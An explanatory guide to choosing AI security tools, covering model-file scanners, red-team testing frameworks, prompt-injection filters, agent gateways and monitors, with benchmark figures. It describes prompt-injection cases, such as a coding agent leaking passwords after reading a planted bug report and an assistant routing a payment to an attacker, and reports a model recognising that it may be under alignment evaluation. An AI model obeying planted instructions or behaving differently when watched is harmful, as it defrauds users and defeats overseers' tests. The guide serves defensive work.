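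DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model from OpenAI, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In seven of 20 false alarms, the default model described the file's behaviour as normal and then labelled the file malicious. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still detected the attack, but one attempt is weak evidence that it can resist such text.

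### How many alarms are real?

Because malicious models are rare, even a scanner with a false-positive rate of about 6.3% can raise far more false alarms than real ones. On the PickleBall set, PickleScan had a recall of about 94% (79/84) and a false-positive rate of about 6.3% (16/252). Suppose a hub holds a million model files and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 100 malicious files and 999,900 clean ones. At the same rates, PickleScan would flag about 94 of the malicious files and about 63,500 of the clean ones, so only about 1 alarm in 680 would be real.

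Better recall would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, while reducing false alarms would raise it far more. If PickleScan caught all 100 malicious files, about 1 alarm in 640 would be real. With DITTO's results on its benchmark (no misses and seven false alarms in 959 benign files), about 1 in 74 would be real.

The assumed rate of 1 malicious model in 10,000 is plausible. By August 2026, Ali and Case had scanned about 329,000 models on Hugging Face with ModelShield and found 146 malicious ones, or roughly 4 in 10,000. But they describe only four as real-world malware, or about 1 in 82,000. Both rates are minimums because ModelShield misses some files.

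Ali and Case also directly measured the share of alarms that were real. They ran the list-based scanners on 10,000 models from their scan, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. Manual inspection confirmed that eight of the flagged models were malicious, or 1 in 71. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before the harmful code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of tool, since each catches files that the other misses.

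If attackers do not adapt, PickleScan in this example would pass about six malicious files along with 936,000 clean ones, so a file that passed would have only about a 1 in 157,000 chance of being malicious. But an attacker can test a file against PickleScan and upload it only once it passes, which reduces the scanner's recall for that file to zero.

Unlike a hub, a company that downloads a few models a year may see one alarm, and somebody can take an afternoon to investigate it. The alarm will probably be false, but a false alarm does little harm compared with the theft of customer accounts. The company could also avoid most of the problem by choosing a safetensors copy of the model.

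### One label from several scanners

Hugging Face runs several scanners on the files in its hub. Its *Malware Scanning* explains that the hub scans every file each time someone changes a repository. When Digregorio and colleagues tested the system, it used PickleScan, ClamAV (a general antivirus program), and commercial model scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. The malware-checking service VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on the hub.

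The hub labels each file with the most severe of these verdicts. If three scanners find nothing and the fourth reports a file as unsafe, the label is "Unsafe". This rule helps when some scanners miss a harmful file, but it also lets a false alarm from any one scanner determine the label.

Digregorio and colleagues observed both effects when they uploaded test files with Hugging Face's permission. Protect AI was the only scanner to detect one of their attacks on Keras, and its detection was enough for the hub to label the file "Unsafe". But the hub also gave this label to a harmless Keras model because it contained a Lambda layer, which can hold arbitrary Python code but in this case held code that did nothing.

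The most worrying result was that the hub labelled two malicious files in the Skops format "Safe", although none of the scanners supported that format. PickleScan returned "not a pickle", JFrog returned "not a model", and ClamAV and Protect AI reported no issue. The files were labelled "Safe" because none of these verdicts counted as severe. A separate label for unsupported formats would fix this particular problem.

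A missing scan result is also ambiguous. According to Hugging Face, a file with no badge may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. Qin and colleagues collected 10,125 possible pickle files from popular new repositories. Of these, 1,266 had no valid result, and 685 of those used pickle. The team inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious.

Even when a file had a result, the hub's label was weak evidence of whether it was harmful. The hub had marked 5,840 files as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues examined the 21 and found them all benign; most were image-recognition models that used `getattr`. In Ali and Case's scan, by contrast, the hub had fully flagged only six of the 41 malicious models and partly flagged one more. JFrog also warns in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some models the hub marks as dangerous are harmless and some malicious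 ones are unmarked.

Many users probably trust the label more than the evidence justifies. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed a small, unrepresentative sample of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners. For the support company, the individual verdicts are more useful than the combined label because they show whether any scanner could read the file.

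## What do attack tests and runtime monitors show about a deployed model?

A model whose file passes every scanner may still grant refunds to anyone who words the request a certain way. The support company can look for these failures before release by attacking its own assistant, and after release by monitoring what the assistant reads, writes and does.

### The parts of an attack-testing tool

An attack-testing tool has four parts: a set of attack prompts, a connection to the target, a judge that labels each response as a success or failure for the attacker, and a report. The report's main figure is usually the attack success rate, the number of responses labelled as successes divided by the number of attempts.

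According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak's "probes" send the prompts, its "generators" connect to the target, and its "detectors" check each response for the failure the probe was meant to cause. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes and by default requests five responses to each prompt. It writes every attempt to a report and lists the successful ones in a separate hit log. The target can be a bare model or a whole application. The support company should test the whole assistant, because a real attacker would have to get past its filters and could exploit its refund tool.

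Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors develop *PyRIT*, now at version 1.2.1. It can run multi-turn attacks, adapting each message to the target's last reply, and it has a browser interface for manual testing. Promptfoo generates attacks for a particular application, and developers can run it automatically whenever they change their code.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for evaluating language models that can also run attack tests. A dataset supplies the inputs, "solvers" obtain the model's answers, and "scorers" grade them. The institute still maintains Inspect and released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* in September 2026. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect.

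According to its project page, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains open source. A team that tests an OpenAI model with Promptfoo is therefore using the model supplier's own tool, though anyone can read its code, including the instructions it gives its judges. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a separate managed service for enterprise customers.

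### Why two tools report different success rates

Tools send different prompts, and an old, widely published attack will probably work less often than one written for the target. They also count attempts differently. If an attack works on a model 3% of the time, a tool that tries it once per test case will report a success rate of about 3%. A tool that makes ten independent attempts per case and counts the case as a success if any of them works will report about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

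The results of an attack test also depend on temperature, a sampling setting that controls how much randomness goes into each response. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, so five responses to one prompt will be almost identical. At a higher temperature, the responses vary more, so five attempts may reveal a rarer failure.

Two tools can score the same responses to the same prompts differently because they use different judges. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 responses from three models in 25 of Garak's attack categories. Most of Garak's judges follow fixed rules, such as checking for a typical refusal phrase. The team relabelled the responses using a language model as the judge. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

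Erez and colleagues had another language model check the responses in those 22 categories to estimate which judge was right. Garak's judges agreed with this checker 72% of the time, and the language-model judge agreed with it 89% of the time. Garak's judges did better in four categories, but in one category they agreed with the checker on only 2% of responses. The team estimates that a reported success rate can be as much as 33 percentage points too high or too low.

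The checker was also imperfect. It agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, but that human was one of the researchers, and in 10 of the 14 disagreements the checker had counted a failed attack as a success. The tests also used version 0.13.2 of Garak, so some of its judges may have improved since. Using a language model to judge every category added only $5.25 to the cost of a scan, and replacing just the few worst judges raised accuracy to about 82% for 15 cents.

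As with model scanners, false alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If a model resists all 100 attacks, a judge that wrongly labels 3% of harmless responses as successes will still report about three successful attacks. Somebody should therefore read the attempts labeled successful before anyone acts on the success rate.

### Three successes in 100 attempts

Suppose the company's test records three successes in 100 attempts, and staff have read and confirmed all three. The best single estimate of the success rate is 3%, but models with quite different rates could produce the same count. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval is 0.62% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 0.62%, only about 2.5% of such tests would produce three or more successes. If it were 8.5%, about 2.5% would produce three or fewer.

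If p is the success rate, the chance of at least one success in 50 further independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance is 78% if p is 3%, 27% if p is at the lower end of the interval, and 99% if p is at the upper end. So we can't tell from this test whether an attacker with 50 attempts will probably fail or almost certainly succeed.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because Garak generates five responses per prompt by default, so 100 attempts cover only 20 prompts. If all three successes came from one prompt, that prompt worked three times out of five, and an attacker who found it would use it again. The test would have found one effective prompt in 20, with an interval of 0.1% to 25% for the share of such prompts. A useful report therefore lists successes by prompt as well as in total.

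The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Four tools against the same applications

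A fair comparison of attack tools needs the same targets for every tool and a judge that is independent of them. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison using ten open-source agent applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a banking assistant. Each of its 46 scenarios has a policy that the attacker tries to make the application break. A separate program checks the application's records to decide whether the attack succeeded. If an agent claims to have disclosed a secret, for example, the attack counts only if the secret reached someone who should not have it.

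The study ran four tools, PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam, three times on every scenario. PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each caused a verified violation in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam in 29 (21.0%). Chance could easily account for a gap of six runs, so the results give little reason to prefer one tool over another for its success rate.

The tools also found mostly the same weaknesses. PyRIT and Dreadnode each succeeded at least once in 15 scenarios, and at least one of the four tools succeeded in 18. All four succeeded in 12 of those 18. In four others, only one tool succeeded, and only in one of its three runs. Some of the apparent benefit of combining tools may therefore come from making twelve attempts instead of three. Promptfoo, for instance, failed in all three runs of a scenario about a confidential memo but succeeded in a separate run that Zhou and colleagues present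 as a case study. More runs would be affordable, since PyRIT's own use of language models cost roughly half a cent to two cents per run.

No tool succeeded in the other 28 scenarios, but Zhou and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the applications were secure there. In one banking run, the assistant chose the attacker as the recipient of a payment and then asked the user to confirm. The test ended there, so no money moved and the attack counted as a failure, though the bank would still want to know about it. A judge that looked only at the choice of recipient would have counted the attack as a success.

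The rates are weak evidence about other systems, because the applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small models from 2025, and attackers who planted text in a document or web page had only one try per run. The study is more useful as a comparison of tools. It also goes further than an earlier study by Brokman and colleagues (2025), which covered scanners for conversational models and, according to Zhou and colleagues, found them unreliable at recognising successful attacks.

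### Where filters, gateways and monitors sit

Once customers are using the assistant, the company can place checks at several points.

| Component | Position | What it sees | What it typically records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Between the customer and the model | A message, sometimes with the earlier conversation | A risk score and whether it blocked the message |
| Tool-output filter | Between a tool and the model | A ticket, web page or database record | A risk score and whether it removed the text |
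| Output filter | Between the model and the customer | A response, often with the request | A risk score and whether it blocked the response |
| Agent gateway | Between the model and its tools | A proposed action, its details and the account behind it | Whether it allowed the action, and under which rule |
| Drift monitor | Beside the running system | Statistics on many inputs and outputs | Changes from an earlier baseline |
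| Abuse monitor | Beside the running system | Many sessions, grouped by account | Accounts with suspicious patterns |

A filter or gateway can stop an attack before it does harm, but it adds a delay and can block legitimate work. A monitor usually adds no delay because it reads the records afterwards, but by then the attack may already have done harm, such as triggering a refund.

### How well filters do on prompts

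*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. None of its three authors works for a company that sells filters. Some systems were specialised filters, and others were general language models instructed to act as filters. The table shows some of the systems with the highest recall on each task. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model ignore its safety rules.

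| Task | Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Harmful responses | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (specialised) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s |
| Harmful responses | GPT-5.2 (general) | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
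| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard (specialised) | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |

At detecting harmful requests and responses, the best specialised filters matched the best general models and were faster. The false-positive rates of 0.0% come from 300 harmless examples, so the true rates could be as high as about 1%. The measured delays exclude network time for filters that ran on the team's own machines.

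To test whether filters recognise harmful intent, Waibl and colleagues worded harmless requests like jailbreaks and counted any alarm on them as false. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of these requests, which suggests that it mostly reacts to the wording. Counting these alarms as false is a labelling choice, and a company might be glad to block such messages anyway, since few genuine customers write that way. General models handled these prompts better. GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests and detected 90.5% of jailbreaks. All the filters had gaps, however, and median recall was below 12% for one of the 13 attack techniques.

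An early run also showed that test data can favour a particular filter. A small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other filters, on examples that another Mistral model had partly written. After the team had a different model paraphrase those examples, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores changed little.

### The same filters inside an agent

BELLS-O did not test filters inside agents, where most of the text to screen comes from tools. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that the support company would probably regret choosing PIGuard, even though the BELLS-O results might well lead the company to choose it, with a recall of 92.1% and almost no false alarms.

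Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated environments in which agents handle tasks such as banking, travel and retail orders. Both come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the outputs, which were therefore known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and repeated the calls, so any output that had changed contained an attack.

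Filters of this kind return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. The second and third columns below use each filter's default threshold. The last three show recall when Liu set the threshold so that each filter flagged 1% of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older test made of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
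|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

At its default threshold, the PIGuard filter flagged even a message confirming a password change. A task fails if the filter blocks any of the task's tool outputs. The average task had three or four, so flagging 29.5% of all outputs would stop 59.8% of the tasks. Raising the threshold solves this problem but lets nearly all the AgentDojo attacks through.

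The training data seems to explain the difference. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, but not the BIPIA attacks Liu used for testing. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of the others when they appeared inside tool outputs. Horizon-Labs' training data contained none of the test attacks that Liu searched for, but it included instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs. A filter apparently learns to recognize attacks in the kinds of text it was trained on, and having seen an attack's wording helps little in other kinds of text.

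The 15 filters' ranks on BIPIA had almost no relationship to their ranks on AgentDojo. False-alarm rates were more consistent, in that filters that often flagged harmless outputs in one agent environment tended to do so in the other. The company can easily measure these rates by running candidate filters on its own tool outputs, without writing any attacks. More caution is warranted with the recall figures, because Liu used only published attacks and expects that attackers who adapt to a filter would get through more often.

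Low false-alarm rates may not hold for every kind of text either. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of the harmless tool outputs, but in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) it flagged 15% of harmless texts on subjects close to security. Two filters trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of the same texts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested another filter, LLM Guard, on attacks mixed with harmless prompts that resembled attacks. With a false-positive limit of 5%, LLM Guard caught only 0.3% of the attacks. A company whose customers send tickets about phishing emails or stolen passwords should include those tickets in its own test.

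### What gateways and monitors can see

An agent gateway can limit what the refund tool does, so it does not have to detect an attack. The support company could allow refunds of at most $50, once per order, and only to the customer who placed that order.

A harmful action can consist of individually permitted steps. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a bug report containing hidden instructions, then leaks passwords and deletes the project's history. The agent has all the permissions of the developer who runs it, so its log shows only ordinary tool calls.

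A gateway may also lack the context it needs to refuse a request. In the memo case from Zhou and colleagues' study, a user without access to the memo told an assistant that a manager had approved the request. The assistant accepted this claim and requested the contents from a second agent, without mentioning the user or its initial refusal. A gateway that inspected only the message between the two agents would have had little basis for blocking it. To block such a request, the system would have to pass the original user's identity with every request and check it against the memo's access list.

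There is less research on controls for deployed systems than on attacks. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and counted 11 on attacks, 12 on defences and 10 benchmarks, but only 2 on operations. They judge the literature weak on these controls and on ways to withdraw an agent's permissions.

Monitors can detect patterns that no single action reveals if they group the records usefully. Suppose the assistant normally issues about 100 refunds a day, varying randomly by about 20 either way. A drift monitor tracking the daily total would not detect five fraudulent refunds. An abuse monitor that counts refunds per account would flag them if all five went to one account, but not if the attacker used five accounts.

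In that case, the company may learn of the fraud only when an accountant or a customer complains, and the investigation will depend on what the logs contain. An investigator can't tell why the assistant issued a refund from a record that it did so at 14:02. If the log also includes the ticket the model had just read, the investigator can check the ticket for planted instructions. The log will then also contain customers' personal data, so the company has to protect it and decide how long to keep it.

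## How should a team choose and combine tools?

The support company cannot buy and staff every kind of scanner, screen, filter and monitor, and some of them would do little for its assistant. It can narrow the choice in five steps:

1. List the assets, meaning whatever an attacker could steal, change or misuse.
2. List the threats to those assets, starting from a public catalogue.
3. Mark the lifecycle stages at which somebody could prevent or detect each threat.
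4. Fill in a table with a row for each threat and a column for each candidate tool.
5. Run the candidates on the team's own files, data and messages.

The first step keeps the others manageable. The company's main assets are its customers' account data, the refund tool, the ticket dataset and the fine-tuned weights. Most threat catalogues include model theft, but anyone can download the base model for free, so the company can rank model theft below refund fraud.

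### Catalogues of threats

A catalogue helps a team notice threats it would not have thought of. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, adds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). EC-Council, a security training company, gives a later count of 170, apparently including sub-techniques. To help teams prioritise, ATLAS labels each technique by the evidence for its use. The label "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes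 a filter based on these labels. For the third step, a team can start from the survey by Patel and colleagues, who assign ATLAS techniques to the phases of a machine-learning pipeline.

OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, publishes much shorter lists. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10 includes data poisoning and model theft, and its top ten for language-model applications begins with prompt injection. The support company needs both lists because it trains a model and deploys one that reads messages from strangers.

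The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is more useful for understanding an attack than as a checklist. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft with the same title that focuses on attacks on agents. Comments are open until 18 December.

None of these catalogues is complete, so a team should expect to add rows of its own. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several cooperating agents. OWASP's list for agents came first with 65.3% coverage, but that figure is probably too high. The scale had three points, apparently from 1 to 3, and 65.3% looks like the average score divided by 3. A framework that covered nothing would then get 33%, and OWASP's coverage would be about 48%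 on a scale that starts at zero. This would also fit the paper's statement that no framework covers a majority of any category of threat. The threat list has its own biases, because a generative model suggested the threats and one certified specialist did the initial review.

### What the OpenSSF guide maps and omits

OpenSSF's August 2025 guide illustrates much of this method. It assigns the threats in OWASP's machine-learning list to nine stages and describes an attack for each pairing of threat and stage. It also lists security measures and open-source tools for every stage. At the data stage, for instance, the threats include poisoning, and the tools include Great Expectations and a program for versioning datasets.

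The guide links both threats and tools to stages, but it does not link threats to tools, so a reader who matches them by stage will get some false pairs. For example, model theft and Garak both appear at the serving stage, but Garak tests a model's responses and does not prevent theft. ModelScan appears only at the stage where software automatically builds and tests the pipeline, but the support company should scan its base model earlier, before anyone loads it for a first experiment.

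The guide also concentrates on classic machine learning. Its list of threats omits prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools, which are probably the support company's most pressing problems. It covers few commercial products because, as OpenSSF explained on releasing it, it was meant to fill a gap in practical guidance on open-source tools. It has no figures on how well any tool works. OpenSSF calls the tool lists "not comprehensive" and does not claim that they contain the best tools, so a team can use them to find candidates but not to rank them.

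### Coverage is not performance

A tick in a threat-by-tool table means only that the tool addresses the threat in some form. It doesn't show what share of attacks the tool catches. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, describes the same problem with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Security teams often colour a technique green once they have any detection rule for it, so two organisations with the same green box may have very different defences.

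Feffer proposes replacing the colour with two measurements. Implementation coverage is how many of the distinct ways of carrying out a technique the rules can detect, such as two out of eight. Detection quality combines robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid, and precision here means how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for a particular filename is precise but not robust, because the attacker can rename the file.

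Ali and Case's data allow a similar count for model scanners. They tested 25 variants of a malicious pickle-based file. Fifteen called different functions to run the attack, and ten changed how the file was packed or written.

| Scanner | Function variants caught (of 15) | Packing variants caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 2 |
| PickleScan | 11 | 3 |
| Fickling | 15 | 3 |
| ModelAudit | 14 | 5 |
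| ModelShield | 15 | 10 |

All five scanners would get a tick for "malicious model file". The test favours ModelShield, because Ali and Case gave every variant a payload that does something visible when it runs. But a tick would hide differences among the other four that are large enough to matter.

### Two scanners on the same 84 files

A second scanner may catch malicious files that the first one misses. Of the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall set, ModelScan missed nine and PickleScan missed five. If the company rejects any file that either scanner flags, it misses only the files that both scanners miss. That could be as many as five files, if ModelScan also missed all five that PickleScan missed, or none, if the scanners missed different files.

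PickleScan missed five of the 84 files and ModelScan missed nine. If the misses were independent, the expected number of files missed by both would be 5 × 9/84, or about 0.5. Ali and Case do not report the full overlap, but they do report that one file escaped all the list-based scanners, so the true number is between one and five. That file is the mislabelled one with no malicious code, and without it the range is zero to four.

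PickleScan and ModelScan are unlikely to miss attacks independently, because both rely on lists of forbidden functions. People compile such lists from the same published attacks and known dangerous functions, so a function missing from one list is often missing from the other. Of the 15 function variants, PickleScan caught the seven that ModelScan caught, plus four more. Both tools missed the remaining four, which use functions from the mathematics libraries NumPy and SymPy. If the misses had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about two (8 × 4/15). For these attacks, a company that already used PickleScan would have gained nothing by adding ModelScan.

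Fickling caught all four, but its default list also rejects almost every clean model. Adding more scanners of a similar type also has limits. ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit together caught 20 of the 25 variants but missed the five files that used compression in the Joblib format. Only ModelShield, which runs the model, caught those.

The same overlap also limits false alarms. ModelScan and PickleScan each flagged 16 of the 252 benign files, and Ali and Case describe these as the same 16. Rejecting a file when either scanner flags it therefore still produces 16 false alarms, compared with about 31 if the false alarms had been independent. If staff see one merged alarm per file, the second scanner gives them no extra false alarms to review in this test. However, two tools that raise the same false alarms probably use similar rules, and they may also miss the same malicious files.

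### "Flag if either" and "flag if both"

The arithmetic works for any two tools. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of bad items that the tools miss, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of good items that they flag by mistake. The ranges below assume that m₁ + m₂ and f₁ + f₂ are each at most 1.

| | Flag if either tool does | Flag only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items missed | Between 0 and the smaller of m₁ and m₂ | Between the larger of m₁ and m₂ and m₁ + m₂ |
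| The same, if misses are independent | m₁m₂ | m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ |
| Good items flagged | Between the larger of f₁ and f₂ and f₁ + f₂ | Between 0 and the smaller of f₁ and f₂ |
| The same, if false alarms are independent | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁f₂ |

A team with two tools can raise an alarm when either tool does, or only when both do. The "either" rule misses no more threats than the better tool alone, but it raises at least as many false alarms as the noisier one. The "both" rule raises no more false alarms than the quieter tool, but it misses at least as many threats as the weaker one. The better rule depends on how much harm missed threats and false alarms would each do. A company that downloads a few models a year can investigate every alarm, so it should use the "either" rule.

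The hub with a million files has a stronger reason to require that both tools flag a file, because only about 1 in 680 PickleScan alarms there would be real. If ModelScan's results were independent of PickleScan's, requiring both would cut the false-positive rate from 6.3% to 0.4%, and about 1 in 49 alarms would be real. Recall would fall from 94% to 84%. But if both tools raised the same false alarms, as they did in the PickleBall test, requiring both would lower recall without reducing false alarms.

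Some teams run a fast scanner on every file and send only the flagged files to a slow one. A file is then reported only if both scanners flag it, because the slow scanner never checks files the fast one missed. This saves computing time but cannot improve recall.

These figures don't hold if an attacker tests a file on both scanners before publishing it. In that case, a second tool helps most if the attacker can't easily test against it or if it works differently from the first.

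### Other reasons to choose one tool over another

The company should first check which file formats a tool's maker lists as supported, because a scanner cannot find problems in files it cannot read. It should also check how the tool reports those files. Support can also depend on the test machine. ModelShield accepts 36 formats but runs only on Linux, and Ali and Case's test setup left out several less common libraries.

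Staff time spent checking alarms can cost more than the tool. Suppose the assistant reads 2,000 tool outputs a day and each alarm takes five minutes to check. If a filter flags 0.6% of harmless outputs, as Prompt Guard 2 did in Liu's AgentDojo test, staff would spend about an hour a day checking false alarms. At PIGuard's rate of 29.5%, they would spend about 49 hours. Checking time also depends on what the tool reports. Qin and colleagues point out that PickleScan and ModelScan report a dangerous import without showing how the file uses it, so a reviewer has to find out. Fickling shows much more of the file's structure, but the important lines can be hard to find among routine ones.

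The access a tool needs is itself a risk. A runtime filter reads customers' messages, and if it is an outside service, those messages leave the company. A scanner that loads suspect models should run on a separate machine without passwords or customer data, as Ali and Case's did. OpenSSF recommends getting tools from trusted sources, patching them regularly and giving people only the access to them that their roles require. The tools' own accounts should be limited in the same way, so a drift monitor, for example, should not have permission to issue refunds.

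Update speed matters because new attacks keep appearing. ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness reasoning, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The company can look up how long a tool's maintainers took to respond to the last few published bypasses. It should also repeat its own tests after each update, since new rules can cause new false alarms.

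The company should be able to export every result in an open, documented format that identifies each file by its digest. Without this, it cannot easily merge duplicate alarms, compare two tools file by file or move to another product. A suite from one supplier may reduce the work of connecting tools, but the company can still assess each part with the same table and tests.

The licence determines whether the company may use the tool commercially, read and change its rules, and keep using a copy if the maintainer stops working on it. Some filters are models, and their weights may have a different licence from the code.

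### The support company's table

The table below applies the first four steps to the assistant. P means a tool can prevent the attack without having to recognise it, D means it may detect the attack, and L means it limits the damage. These marks show only coverage.

| Threat | Model scanner | Signature check | Library scanner | Poison screen | Attack tests | Runtime filter | Gateway limits | Abuse monitor |
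|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hidden in the model file | D | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Backdoor in the base model | – | – | – | – | D | – | L | D |
| Weights swapped before release | – | P | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Known flaw in a library | – | – | D | – | – | – | – | – |
| Malicious tickets in the training data | – | – | – | D | D | – | L | D |
| Instructions hidden in a message or ticket | – | – | – | – | D | D | L | D |
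| Memorised personal data in a reply | – | – | – | – | D | D | – | – |

A row can have several marks and still be poorly defended. The row for malicious tickets has four, but poison screens have performed badly on small text datasets, attack testers are unlikely to guess a secret trigger, and the monitor acts only after the first refunds have gone out. The gateway's cap on refunds does not depend on detection, so it is the most dependable protection in that row. It also helps against a backdoored base model and prompt injection, so the company should set it up first.

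Other rows take little effort to fill. The library scanner and the signature check are ordinary software tools, and each is the only one that covers its row. Accepting only safetensors files removes most of the risk in the first row, so the model scanner is needed only for stray pickle files. Masking personal details in the tickets before training would reduce the risk in the last row.

That leaves the runtime filter, where performance varies most and the company has to run its own test. It could try each filter on 1,000 recent tool outputs that staff have checked and count how many it flags. It could then plant 60 attacks in copies of real tickets. The results should list what each filter did with each item. Suppose one filter misses 12 of the 60 attacks and another misses 15. If the misses were independent, the two together would miss about three. But if the results show that both filters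 miss the same ten attacks, adding the second would stop only two more, and lowering the refund cap might be a better use of the company's effort.

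## What does a suite from one supplier leave uncovered?

The support company could avoid some of this work by buying a suite, in which one supplier sells and integrates tools for several lifecycle stages. Suites have become more common because large companies have bought many of the start-ups that made the separate tools. The table lists some of these deals by the year the buyer announced them.

| Buyer | Start-up | Announced | What the start-up was best known for |
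|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | 2024 | Model tests and runtime filters |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 2025 | Model scanners, attack tests and runtime filters |
| Snyk | Invariant Labs | 2025 | Scanners and filters for agents' tools |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | 2025 | Filters and monitoring for staff use of AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | 2025 | Runtime filters and attack tests |
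| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 2025 | Runtime filters |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 2025 | Runtime filters and attack tests |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | 2026 | Attack tests |

Most of these purchases concern deployment. None of the eight start-ups was best known for finding poisoned training data or recording training runs. Palo Alto Networks likewise promotes Prisma AIRS for scanning models, testing them, and protecting applications and agents in use. Cisco promotes AI Defense for finding a company's AI systems, testing them, and filtering their traffic. With either suite, the support company would probably still need its own way to screen the tickets and record the fine-tuning run.

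### The case for one supplier

A suite has advantages for a small security team because the company signs one contract, reviews one supplier's handling of personal data and trains its staff on one console. If a filter update breaks the gateway, the supplier cannot blame another company's product.

Joining records from different products may be worth more than any of this. Suppose a ticket contains hidden instructions and the assistant then issues a refund. The filter gave the ticket a score just below its threshold, the gateway recorded a permitted refund, and the abuse monitor recorded the account's third refund in a week. None of these records would worry anyone on its own. If the products share a session number, staff can see all three records together. If the products come from different suppliers, staff may have to match the records by timestamp.

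The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) argues that existing MCP security products consider threats in isolation, so they miss attacks that combine individually harmless tools, such as one that reads private files and one that sends email. The paper promotes a rival product, but any security tool that examines only one component has this problem.

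These benefits depend on whether the supplier has integrated its products or just put them behind one login. During a trial, the company could ask the supplier to trace one refund from the ticket to the customer's account. It should also ask for an export of the same records.

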